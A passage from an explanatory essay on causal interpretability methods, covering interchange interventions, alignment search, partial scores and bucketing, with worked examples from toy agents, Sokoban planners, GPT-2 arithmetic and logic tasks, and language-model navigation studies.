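The agent errs on one input in eight. The two high-level models to compare differ only in the value they give the door when the lamp is red, which is 0.6 in the subjective model and 0.8 in the true-environment model. An interchange intervention takes the door estimate from the source input and the route's chance from the base input.

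The subjective model predicts the result of all 64 swaps. The true-environment model is wrong only when the source has a red lamp and the base has a route with a chance of 0.7. This is true of four sources and two bases, so the model gets eight swaps wrong and has an IIA of 56/64, or 87.5%. A hypothesis with a wrong number can therefore still score well if the alignment is right.

A location that the network ignores would have a baseline score of 48/64 on the true-environment model and 56/64 on the subjective one, since the subjective model predicts that the swap will change the output in only eight pairs. A score of 56/64 could therefore mean that we have the right location but a wrong number, or that our numbers are right but the network ignores the location.

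If the routes only have chances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the agent makes no errors and both models predict all 36 possible swaps, because 0.6 and 0.8 are both above 0.5. Researchers often test only inputs that the network answers correctly. Here, that would mean dropping the red lamp with the 0.7 route, which leaves 49 pairs. The true-environment model fails on three of them and scores 94%. A researcher who wants to know which model the agent uses should also test the inputs it gets wrong.

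The swaps also can't measure the estimate more precisely than the agent's choices do, because every swap combines a lamp with a route, and each combination is also a real input. Any estimate between 0.5 and 0.7 for red would pass all 64 swaps. The swaps do show where in the network the estimate is and that the agent uses it.

### The same choices from a different belief

A second agent believes the door's value is 0.8 when the lamp is red, which is correct, and 0.45 when it is blue. But it takes the door only when the door is better than the route by at least 0.12. When the lamp is red and the route's value is 0.7, the door is better by only 0.1, so the agent takes the route. In the other five cases where the door is better, the difference is at least 0.15, so the agent takes the door.

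The two agents make the same eight choices and give the same outputs after all 64 swaps. One has a wrong belief and a simple decision rule, and the other has a correct belief and a cautious rule. We can't tell which agent we have from a perfect IIA for the subjective model.

We can tell the two agents apart by finding another decision that depends on the estimate. Suppose we offer each agent a bet that costs 0.7 and pays 1 if the door opens under a red lamp. The first agent declines because it puts the probability at 0.6. The second puts it at 0.8 and accepts if it is cautious only about routes. If it is equally cautious about bets, it also declines, because 0.8 is only 0.1 above the price. At a price of 0.65, the first agent declines and the second accepts in either case.

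However, a single bet doesn't solve the problem in general. A third agent might believe 0.72 for red and 0.57 for blue and apply the 0.12 margin to everything. Except in ties, it would make the same choices as the first agent on every route and every bet of this kind.

The either-or goals from the extraction procedure do better. Suppose each agent must say whether ten tries at the door under a red lamp will produce at most k successes or more than k. The first agent switches to "at most k" at k = 6, the second at k = 8 and the third at k = 7. These switch points stay the same whichever answer the margin favors. Repeated tries turn a small difference in the chance of one success into a large difference between the two answers, so a fixed margin matters less. This is another advantage of the deep goals the theorem relies on.

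All this assumes that the agent uses the same estimate each time. A fourth agent could store 0.6 for choosing routes and a separate 0.8 for everything else. Its choices would match those of the second agent, if that agent is cautious only about routes. We can distinguish these two agents by swapping activations, though not by observing their behavior. First, we find the part of the activations that carries the estimate, using only route choices. Then we offer the bet at 0.65 under a red lamp and replace that part with the same part from a run under a blue lamp. If the agent uses one variable for both routes and bets, the estimate drops to 0.45 and the agent declines the bet. If it keeps a separate number for bets, it still accepts.

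That part of the activations might hold only the lamp's color, with later steps computing the estimate from it, much as BERT's apparent entailment variable held two words. Testing this would require an agent that can learn during an episode what the colors mean. Suppose it uses the first agent's numbers. The base has the usual color meanings, a blue lamp and a 0.5 route, and the source also has a blue lamp but reverses the meanings. If the swap carries the estimate, the agent will believe 0.6 and take the door, but if it carries only the color, nothing will change because both lamps are blue.

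### When an estimate counts as wrong

We can call the first agent's 0.6 a mistake only if its internal state represents the door's real chance of opening. By the criteria that Geiger and colleagues take from earlier work by Harding, the state must carry information about that chance, the agent must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the chance.

The door estimate carries information about the chance that the door opens, because both differ between the two lamps. A probe could show this, but successful swaps are evidence that the agent also uses the information.

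Misrepresentation is harder to establish. A swap can insert the wrong value. For example, if we copy the estimate for blue into a run with a red lamp, the agent acts as if the door were less likely to open. But this shows an error only if the state is supposed to match the real chance. In the subjective model, 0.6 is the value that goes with red, so there is no mistake. The mistake appears only when we compare the agent with the true-environment model, which has the lower IIA.

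As with the network that misjudged one pair in the equality task, we can speak of an error only if we take the less accurate model as the standard. One reason Geiger and colleagues gave for doing so is that the larger system may tend to correct the error, and we could look for that here. If the agent's estimate rises from 0.6 toward 0.8 as it repeatedly sees the door open, it makes sense to treat 0.6 as a wrong estimate of the real chance. If the estimate stays at 0.6 however often the door opens, the state may represent something else, such as a chance that training has lowered to allow for risk.

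### Changing the plans of Sokoban agents

Real agents are more complicated than this, and most experiments on them have looked for plans rather than beliefs about probabilities. Several use Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network called DRC, which has no built-in world model. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. The probes can also output "never" for either event.

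They then built levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent take the long one. At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route, until the agent made that move. They used 200 levels with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box. A trial counted as a success only if the agent solved the level the long way. The table compares the success rates, in percent, with those for random directions of similar size.

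| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random directions gave very uneven results, with standard deviations of up to 38 points across five attempts. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the agent has an internal plan and follows it. It is weaker evidence about the agent's model of the world, because a plan, like the chosen route in the door example, depends on both beliefs and a decision rule. Changing the plan therefore doesn't show what the agent expects each move to do.

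The "never" direction is ambiguous in the same way. The agent never steps onto a wall, so adding "never" to a square might cancel a plan to go there, or it might change the agent's picture of the level, as putting a wall there would.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed another DRC agent in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each with one value per square. They found that 59 of these hold planned paths, usually with a separate channel for each direction of movement. Obstacles produce negative values in the same channels. This suggests that the agent may not fully separate "this square is blocked" from "I won't go this way", in which case no swap could change one without changing the other.

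To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the channels respond to the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of these lowered it by 41.3%, and erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5%.

They also changed activations at 10,000 moves to make the agent choose a different action. This worked 99.7% of the time with the channels closest to the output (which hold the next action), 86.3% with those for box movements, and 53.2% with those for the agent's own movements. The last figure is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Ranking hypotheses by how reliably an intervention changes the action will tend to favor the next action itself, the variable that carries the least information about the world.

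The part of the agent that looks most like a world model was in its weights. Some weights extend a planned path by one square in the direction of the move, which encodes where each move leads. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, and the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 level. Scaling the weights intervenes on knowledge that is the same for every input, which activation swaps can't change. But it extended the agent's planning without changing what the agent predicts. A test of the agent's beliefs would have to change where a move leads and check whether the plans change to match.

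Taufeeque and colleagues found that this agent's plan activations don't record path length, even though it loses 0.1 points for each step and generally prefers shorter paths. The agent builds paths outward from the boxes and the targets at the same time. A shorter path usually connects first, and the stronger path then suppresses the other. They used this finding to get the agent to take the longer of two paths. Someone who saw only the agent's behavior might propose a high-level model with a variable for path length. That model would predict most of the agent's choices but be wrong about how it makes them.

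### Scoring errors against an internal map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used an agent's mistakes much as the door example suggests. Their agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares and was given the whole grid as text. They trained a probe to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's activations, then worked out the best moves on that map and on the real grid.

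On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures come from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a lack of interest in the goal. The figure is hard to judge because they don't report a chance level. The moves were selected for being wrong on the real grid, so any other map would do better on them. If the goal lies diagonally from the agent on an open grid, two of the four directions are correct, so many of the mistakes would count as right even on an arbitrary map.

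Of all the agent's moves, about 87% were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% were optimal on the map the probe reconstructed. The agent could still be following its own map, because the probe may have misread it. The probe identified only about 70% to 75% of squares correctly and often marked several neighboring squares as the goal.

Arghal and colleagues then swapped activations between pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. They used only pairs that the model solved correctly. In 456 attempts, swapping activations at any one of three layers never changed the move. Swapping at all layers together did change it, but that is close to replacing the input, so it reveals little about the map. The probe had found information at single layers, but the single-layer swaps gave no evidence that the model used it.

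*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers changed its predictions by editing its internal record of the board, and the edits worked better at several layers than at one. The paper suggests that a network may build and use its world model across many layers, which would make it easier to read at a single layer than to control from there.

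Experiments on robots show why the predicted direction of a change matters. *ManipScope* (2026) replaced a robot policy's internal representations of the future with those from a run with a different instruction, while keeping the robot's inputs the same. It measured both whether the action changed and whether the new action moved toward the other run's target. *ManipScope* concludes that a changed action alone is not evidence that the representations guide the robot toward its goal, but it doesn't rule out that they do.

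The hypothesized maps and plans in these experiments came from probes or direct inspection of the network, and none came from the agent's policy. A single search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that extracted a world model from a policy and then tested it on the same agent's activations. Such a study may well exist, since the search didn't cover earlier work or neuroscience, where researchers also infer an animal's assumptions about its environment from its behavior. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists recovering world models from behavior as an open problem for mathematicians and describes intervening on activations as a harder step beyond that.

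A good first subject would be an agent that learns during each episode, like those in ForkWorld, but still systematically gets some fact about its environment wrong. The extracted model and the true environment would then lead to different predictions.

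## What a partial or failed alignment shows

In such an experiment, the activations might fit neither model well. Researchers who test simpler hypotheses about arithmetic, logic or grammar also often get low or intermediate scores, and their work shows how much we can conclude from such scores.

### What a failed search rules out

A network implements a high-level model if at least one alignment makes the abstraction hold, so one success is enough. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers usually treat an alignment map that predicts the results of the swaps well as sufficient evidence. A failed search shows much less, because it covers only the sites, subspace sizes and kinds of map the researchers tried. It can support the claim that no 64-dimensional linear subspace of layer 6 plays the role of X+Y, but not the claim that the network never computes X+Y. Even the narrower claim assumes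 that the search would have found such a subspace if there were one.

A claim that no alignment exists must also specify which kinds of map it covers. By the triviality theorem, some alignment nearly always exists if any invertible map is allowed, so the claim is usually false without such a restriction.

Sometimes we can rule out a hypothesis at a site without searching for an alignment. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so in the prompt "X+Y+Z=" its activations at the position of Y can't depend on Z. They are the same for 1+3+5 and 1+3+6, although Y+Z is 8 in the first and 9 in the second. No map, however flexible, can recover Y+Z from them. A high-level model also can't be an exact abstraction under any alignment if it and the network give different answers to a real input.

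### Possible causes of a low score

In most cases a low score has several possible causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong site | Search other layers and positions, alone and together | The score rises elsewhere |
| Wrong coordinates | Try larger subspaces or more flexible maps at the same site | The score rises on new inputs, but not for control hypotheses |
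| Poor optimization | Repeat the search from new starting points, and run it on a network known to contain the variable | The runs disagree, or the search fails on the known network too |
| Backup pathways | Swap all the suspected copies together, or disable one and swap another | The combined intervention works where single swaps fail |
| Hypothesis too coarse | Split the variable into parts and search for each | The parts score higher than the whole |
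| Different algorithms for different inputs | Score every pair of inputs separately | Swaps succeed within certain groups of inputs and fail between them |
| No such variable | Run all the checks above and test rival hypotheses | The search works on the known network, and only a rival fits the original |

To check whether the optimization is at fault, researchers can use interchange intervention training to make a control network that contains the variable. *CAuSE* (2025) uses a version of this training to match two models' output probabilities after swaps. If the search also fails on the control network, its failure on the original is little evidence that the variable is absent there. The control shouldn't be easier to search than the original, but interchange intervention training often gives each variable its own neurons, which makes it easy to find. It would be fairer to assign the variable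 to a randomly rotated subspace of the layer under study.

Most experiments change one thing at a time, and Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that such interventions miss backup pathways, where another cause is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose a network records in two places whether a subject is plural, and uses a plural verb if either record is plural. Copying "singular" into one place doesn't change the verb of a plural sentence, because the other record is still plural, but copying "plural" into one place does change the verb of a singular sentence. If both kinds of pair are equally common, swapping one place alone fails on half of the pairs where the verb should change, while swapping both always works.

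An effect can also disappear before it reaches the output. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived without it. In a network, a swap can likewise change an intermediate variable without changing the output.

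Mueller found a case of this in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model that continues the list 1, 2, 3 with 4. An earlier analysis had identified an internal feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but not what activates it, because the analysis kept only features with a clear effect on the answer. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself and found a chain of features leading from specific numbers to lists of numbers and then to increasing lists. Mueller labeled these features by hand and presents the case as an anecdote. Measuring effects on a later internal variable instead of the answer is still a useful check, but tracing every such effect would soon make an explanation too large to read.

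### A failed search that led to a better hypothesis

The recurrent networks that store a symbol's position as the length of a vector show how these checks work together. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks of six sizes to read up to nine symbols and repeat them. Even the smallest networks got 95% of the sequences exactly right. The researchers first guessed that each position had its own linear subspace, then that each pair of neighboring symbols had one. Only after both searches failed on the smallest networks did they propose that position determines scale. This table gives the percentage of interventions that succeeded:

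| Hypothesis | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each symbol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each neighboring pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A different scale for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

To check whether DAS works badly on small networks, Csordás and colleagues also ran it on a small control network that performs the task without receiving its own previous outputs as input. The search succeeded there. They then looked at the gates that control how much each new symbol changes the memory. In the small networks, these gates closed gradually over the sequence, which suggested the third hypothesis. To test it, they replaced a symbol in memory by subtracting its vector and adding another symbol's vector, both scaled for that position.

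The small networks keep track of which symbol came where, but not in separate linear subspaces. The first two rows alone could have led someone to conclude that they don't keep track of it. The third hypothesis leaves 13% to 17% of the interventions on these networks unexplained. We also can't tell from its results how the largest networks work, because all three hypotheses do well on them.

### The largest group without a failure

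Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues say perfect abstraction is unlikely for networks trained on complex real-world tasks. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis is mostly right if 70% of the swaps succeed, or whether the high-level model could be completely misleading. An average such as IIA doesn't show where the failures are.

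In their 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues looked instead for the largest set of inputs on which the abstraction held exactly. The task was to judge how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT got 88% of the test examples right, and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, got 46%. A known algorithm solves the task by working out the relation between matching words, then between matching phrases, and finally between the whole sentences. Geiger and colleagues tested these steps one at a time, using high-level models with a single intermediate variable.

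For each variable, they tried dozens of sites in BERT. At each site, they swapped activations between every ordered pair of 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, a million pairs in all. They linked two examples if the swap gave the predicted output in both directions, then searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other and at least one swap was predicted to change the output.

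The variable for the relation between the two object phrases, such as "bread" and "fresh bread", aligned best. Its alignment held exactly on 383 of the 1,000 examples, at a site in BERT's fourth layer. The next best variable, for negation, reached 214 examples, and the other eleven reached between 55 and 141. In the LSTM, no variable reached more than 25, and the object-phrase variable reached 7.

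Geiger and colleagues also tested 22 similar hypotheses. The object-phrase variable depends on an adjective and a noun from each sentence. The alternatives left out one or two of these four words or added another. All of them did worse, with groups of 88 to 372, compared with 383 for the object-phrase hypothesis. Most of the differences are large, but the difference between 383 and 372 is too small to show which hypothesis is better, especially without a margin of error.

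Pîslar and colleagues consider this test too rigid because a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same group. If 1% of swaps among 1,000 examples failed at random, the largest group without a failure would almost certainly have no more than about 230 members. A hypothesis that is right for 99% of swaps could therefore seem to cover less than a quarter of the inputs.

### Different models for different inputs

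Pîslar and colleagues got intermediate scores when they studied how GPT-2 small adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. They used DAS to search each of the 12 layers for each number, the sum of each pair, and the total. Up to layer 4, they could find X, Y and Z separately. At layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, the scores changed gradually, and no informative hypothesis fit any layer exactly. Of the pairwise sums, X+Y fit best, probably because GPT-2 can use X when it processes Y but can't yet use Z.

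The total had a perfect score in every layer, but swapping X, Y and Z together would have the same effect, so a perfect score doesn't show that the network has added them by that layer. Pîslar and colleagues use the term "trivial model" for the model with only the total.

They suspected that in the middle layers GPT-2 had got further through the computation for some inputs than for others, so they built combined models, which assign each input to one of several simpler models. A combined model might, for instance, represent the network as having already added X and Y for some inputs but still storing Y separately for others. Inputs that fit none of the hypotheses go to the trivial model.

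To divide up the inputs, they scored every pair under each hypothesis as 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both of the swaps succeeded. For each hypothesis, they started with the inputs that had the most successful pairings and added others as long as the group's average score stayed above a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest group to its hypothesis, then repeated the process with the remaining inputs.

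A combined model involves a trade-off between faithfulness and strength. The threshold sets its faithfulness, measured as IIA, and its strength is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. If every input is assigned to the trivial model, faithfulness is perfect but the combined model explains nothing. Assigning every input to X+Y is a strong claim that is often wrong. In layer 7, combined models explained more inputs than single ones at thresholds of 90% to 100%, but there was little difference at 80%.

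In a second task from the paper, GPT-2 evaluates logical formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". At a threshold of 100%, single hypotheses covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs. Combining the original value of X with its value after its own "not" covered 75%, and another combination covered 88%.

Adding a second hypothesis should improve the results somewhat, because each input gets another chance to fit. The procedure also groups the inputs using the same swaps it scores, and it doesn't score swaps between inputs assigned to different hypotheses. It lists which inputs go with which hypothesis but gives no rule for assigning new inputs.

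### Sorting inputs into buckets

A method from 2026 adds such a rule. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) start with a single imperfect alignment and look for the kinds of input on which it works:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, and find an alignment with an intermediate score.
2. Swap activations between every pair of inputs, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output. The result is called an interchangeability graph.
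3. Look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. This is the first bucket. Remove it and repeat if necessary, then put the remaining inputs in a last bucket.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, using either known properties of the input or sparse autoencoder features of the network's activations.

Allowing 2% of the links to be missing makes the test less strict than the 2021 test. Finding the largest group exactly would take too long, so the search builds groups step by step, starting from the ten inputs with the most links, and may miss the largest group.

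Li and colleagues first tried this on a logic task. GPT-2 small reads six symbols, and three comparisons between them, o1, o2 and o3, are each true half the time. The correct answer, o5, is true if o1 and o2 are both true or if o3 is true. The network was right 99.7% of the time. They deliberately began with a high-level model whose only intermediate variable was o5. At one fairly early site, this model scored about 78%.

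We can calculate what the score would be if the site carried only o3. Let o4 stand for "o1 and o2". After a swap, the network would use o3 from the source and o4 from the base, while the high-level model predicts the source's answer, which uses both from the source. If the source's o3 is true, which happens half the time, both answers are true. If it is false, they agree only when base and source have the same o4. Since o4 is true a quarter of the time, the chance of this is 1/16 + 9/16, or 5/8. The expected score is therefore

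1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 = 13/16, or about 81%

This is close to the measured 78%. A site with no effect would score only 53%. The same calculation shows where the failures should be:

| o4 in the base | o4 in the source | Share of all swaps | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 9/16 | 100% |
| True | True | 1/16 | 100% |
| False | True | 3/16 | 50% |
| True | False | 3/16 | 50% |

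Li and colleagues found this pattern in the network. A site where every swap had the same 19% risk of failing would also score 81%, but it wouldn't produce the pattern. The two buckets differed in the value of o4, the variable missing from the hypothesis. In the first bucket o4 was false, so o5 was equal to o3, and in the other o4 was true. Classifiers could also predict the bucket of new inputs, both from the truth values of the comparisons and from the network's internal features.

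They then repeated the procedure for o4. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment at a later position and a partial one at an earlier site. At the earlier site, the inputs in the first bucket all had o1 false, so they split o4 into o1 and o2. They concluded that the network computes "(o1 and o2) or o3" rather than "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)", although the two formulas always give the same answer.

Inferring a variable from the buckets takes some judgment, though. If the earlier site carried only o1, the inputs with o1 false would form a perfect group containing half of all inputs. But there would also be a larger perfect group containing 5/8 of all inputs, most of which share the same value of o2, and a search could return either group. This was a good reason for Li and colleagues to search for each variable directly as well. They found o3 at the first site and o1 at the second, which supports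 their interpretation.

### Buckets in larger language models

In the second experiment, Gemma-2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to say who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model first finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name from it. Li and colleagues swapped all the activations at the last position in layer 15. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs were linked. The good bucket contained mainly questions about the first three statements or the last one, while the other bucket contained mainly questions about the six in between. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) had already found this pattern by checking each position separately.

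When a classifier selected new inputs using only the position, 90% of swaps succeeded on those inputs and 81% of pairs were linked. The second figure is lower because a pair is linked only if swaps succeed in both directions. With sparse autoencoder features, the figures were 98% and 97%, so position doesn't fully determine where the hypothesis works. These features help predict when to trust the hypothesis, but as with any probe, that doesn't show that the model uses them. The buckets also don't explain how Gemma answers questions about the middle statements.

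In the third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace in Llama-3.1 8B that carries the language spoken in a city but not the city's country, continent, time zone or coordinates. They used a version of DAS that rewards swaps for changing the language and leaving answers about the other properties unchanged. On new examples, the IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of the pairs were linked. The method found one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. The other cities fell into a bucket with a very low score. A classifier predicted the buckets with 90% accuracy.

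Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace distinguishes a few major languages instead of representing language in general. The buckets don't establish even this, because a subspace with no effect could produce them too. A swap between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so such a subspace would pass within each language and fail between languages. The largest buckets would then correspond to the most common languages. The smaller bucket in the logic task has the same weakness, because every answer in it is true. The 2021 study's requirement that at least one swap change the output would exclude such buckets, and a stricter version could require many such swaps.

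### When a simpler model explains more

Once we know where a hypothesis fails, we can correct it or accept the errors. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that an approximate abstraction can be faithful enough to count as an explanation.

Suppose a simple model correctly predicts 970 of 1,000 swaps. We could make it fit all 1,000 by adding a list of the 30 exceptions, but it would still predict the same results as the simple model for any new swap. If 28 of the exceptions had something in common, such as o4 being true, we could replace most of the list with one rule that also applies to new inputs. The model with that rule would probably be a better explanation than the simple one.

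A fair comparison therefore needs inputs that weren't used to build either model. If the classifier in the bucketing method can predict which new swaps will fail, the simple model is missing something systematic. Otherwise, the failures may be irregular, or the classifier may lack the relevant information.

The better choice also depends on what we want to know. Geiger and colleagues point to evidence that networks sometimes gradually replace memorized answers with general algorithms. If a network is partway through this change, the simple algorithm may predict its later behavior better than an exact description of its current exceptions. But an engineer who has to prevent failures in the current version needs to know the exceptions, even if they follow no pattern.

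A simple model shouldn't get the same allowance for systematic errors. In the logic task, the model with only o5 is simpler than the full circuit and scores 78%, but it is wrong about what information the site carries.

### What each result would mean for an agent

A model extracted from an agent's behavior remains a good summary of what the agent's choices imply, whatever the swaps' results. The swaps test whether the agent computes the proposed variables and uses them to choose.

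Suppose a robot chooses as if it had a certain chance of getting through a corridor, and this chance differs from place to place. Full alignment would mean that swapping this chance changes the robot's choices as predicted for many goals, including new ones, while control searches fail. We could then conclude that the robot computes something that plays the role of this chance and uses it for all these goals. We would also have reason to expect its choices for all these goals to change together if it lowered its estimate. We couldn't conclude that it has a model of anything that stayed the same throughout the test. Even with a perfect score, we might not know whether the robot has a wrong estimate or a cautious decision rule, as in the door example.

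With partial alignment, the pattern of failures matters more than the overall score. Suppose the robot always computes the estimate but uses it for only half of its goals, and follows fixed habits for the others. If half of the swaps for each goal should change the choice, IIA is 100% for goals where the robot uses the estimate and 50% for the others, or 75% overall. A variable that is equally unreliable for every goal could also score 75%, but scoring each goal separately distinguishes the two cases. In the first case, the extracted model helps explain how the robot chooses for some goals, but only summarizes its choices for the rest.

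Other failures may come from the extraction. An extracted probability is an estimate, so a hypothesis can have the right variables but a slightly wrong probability. These failures should occur mainly when two options are almost equally good. The researcher can adjust the probability and see whether the failures disappear, but should then test the new value on trials not used for the adjustment.

If the search finds no alignment, the agent may still use a world model. The model could be spread over several layers, take a form that the maps can't isolate, or be stored in the weights. A failed search would be more informative if the same search worked on a control agent trained to use the extracted model, and if a rival variable passed the test in the original agent. For example, a robot might store only the ratio at which it switches between options. If swapping that ratio changed its choices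 as predicted and no search found the extracted model's probability, we could reasonably say that the robot uses the ratio for the choices we tested. The extracted model would still predict those choices, but we would have no reason to expect the robot to avoid a blocked corridor it had learned of while pursuing a different goal.
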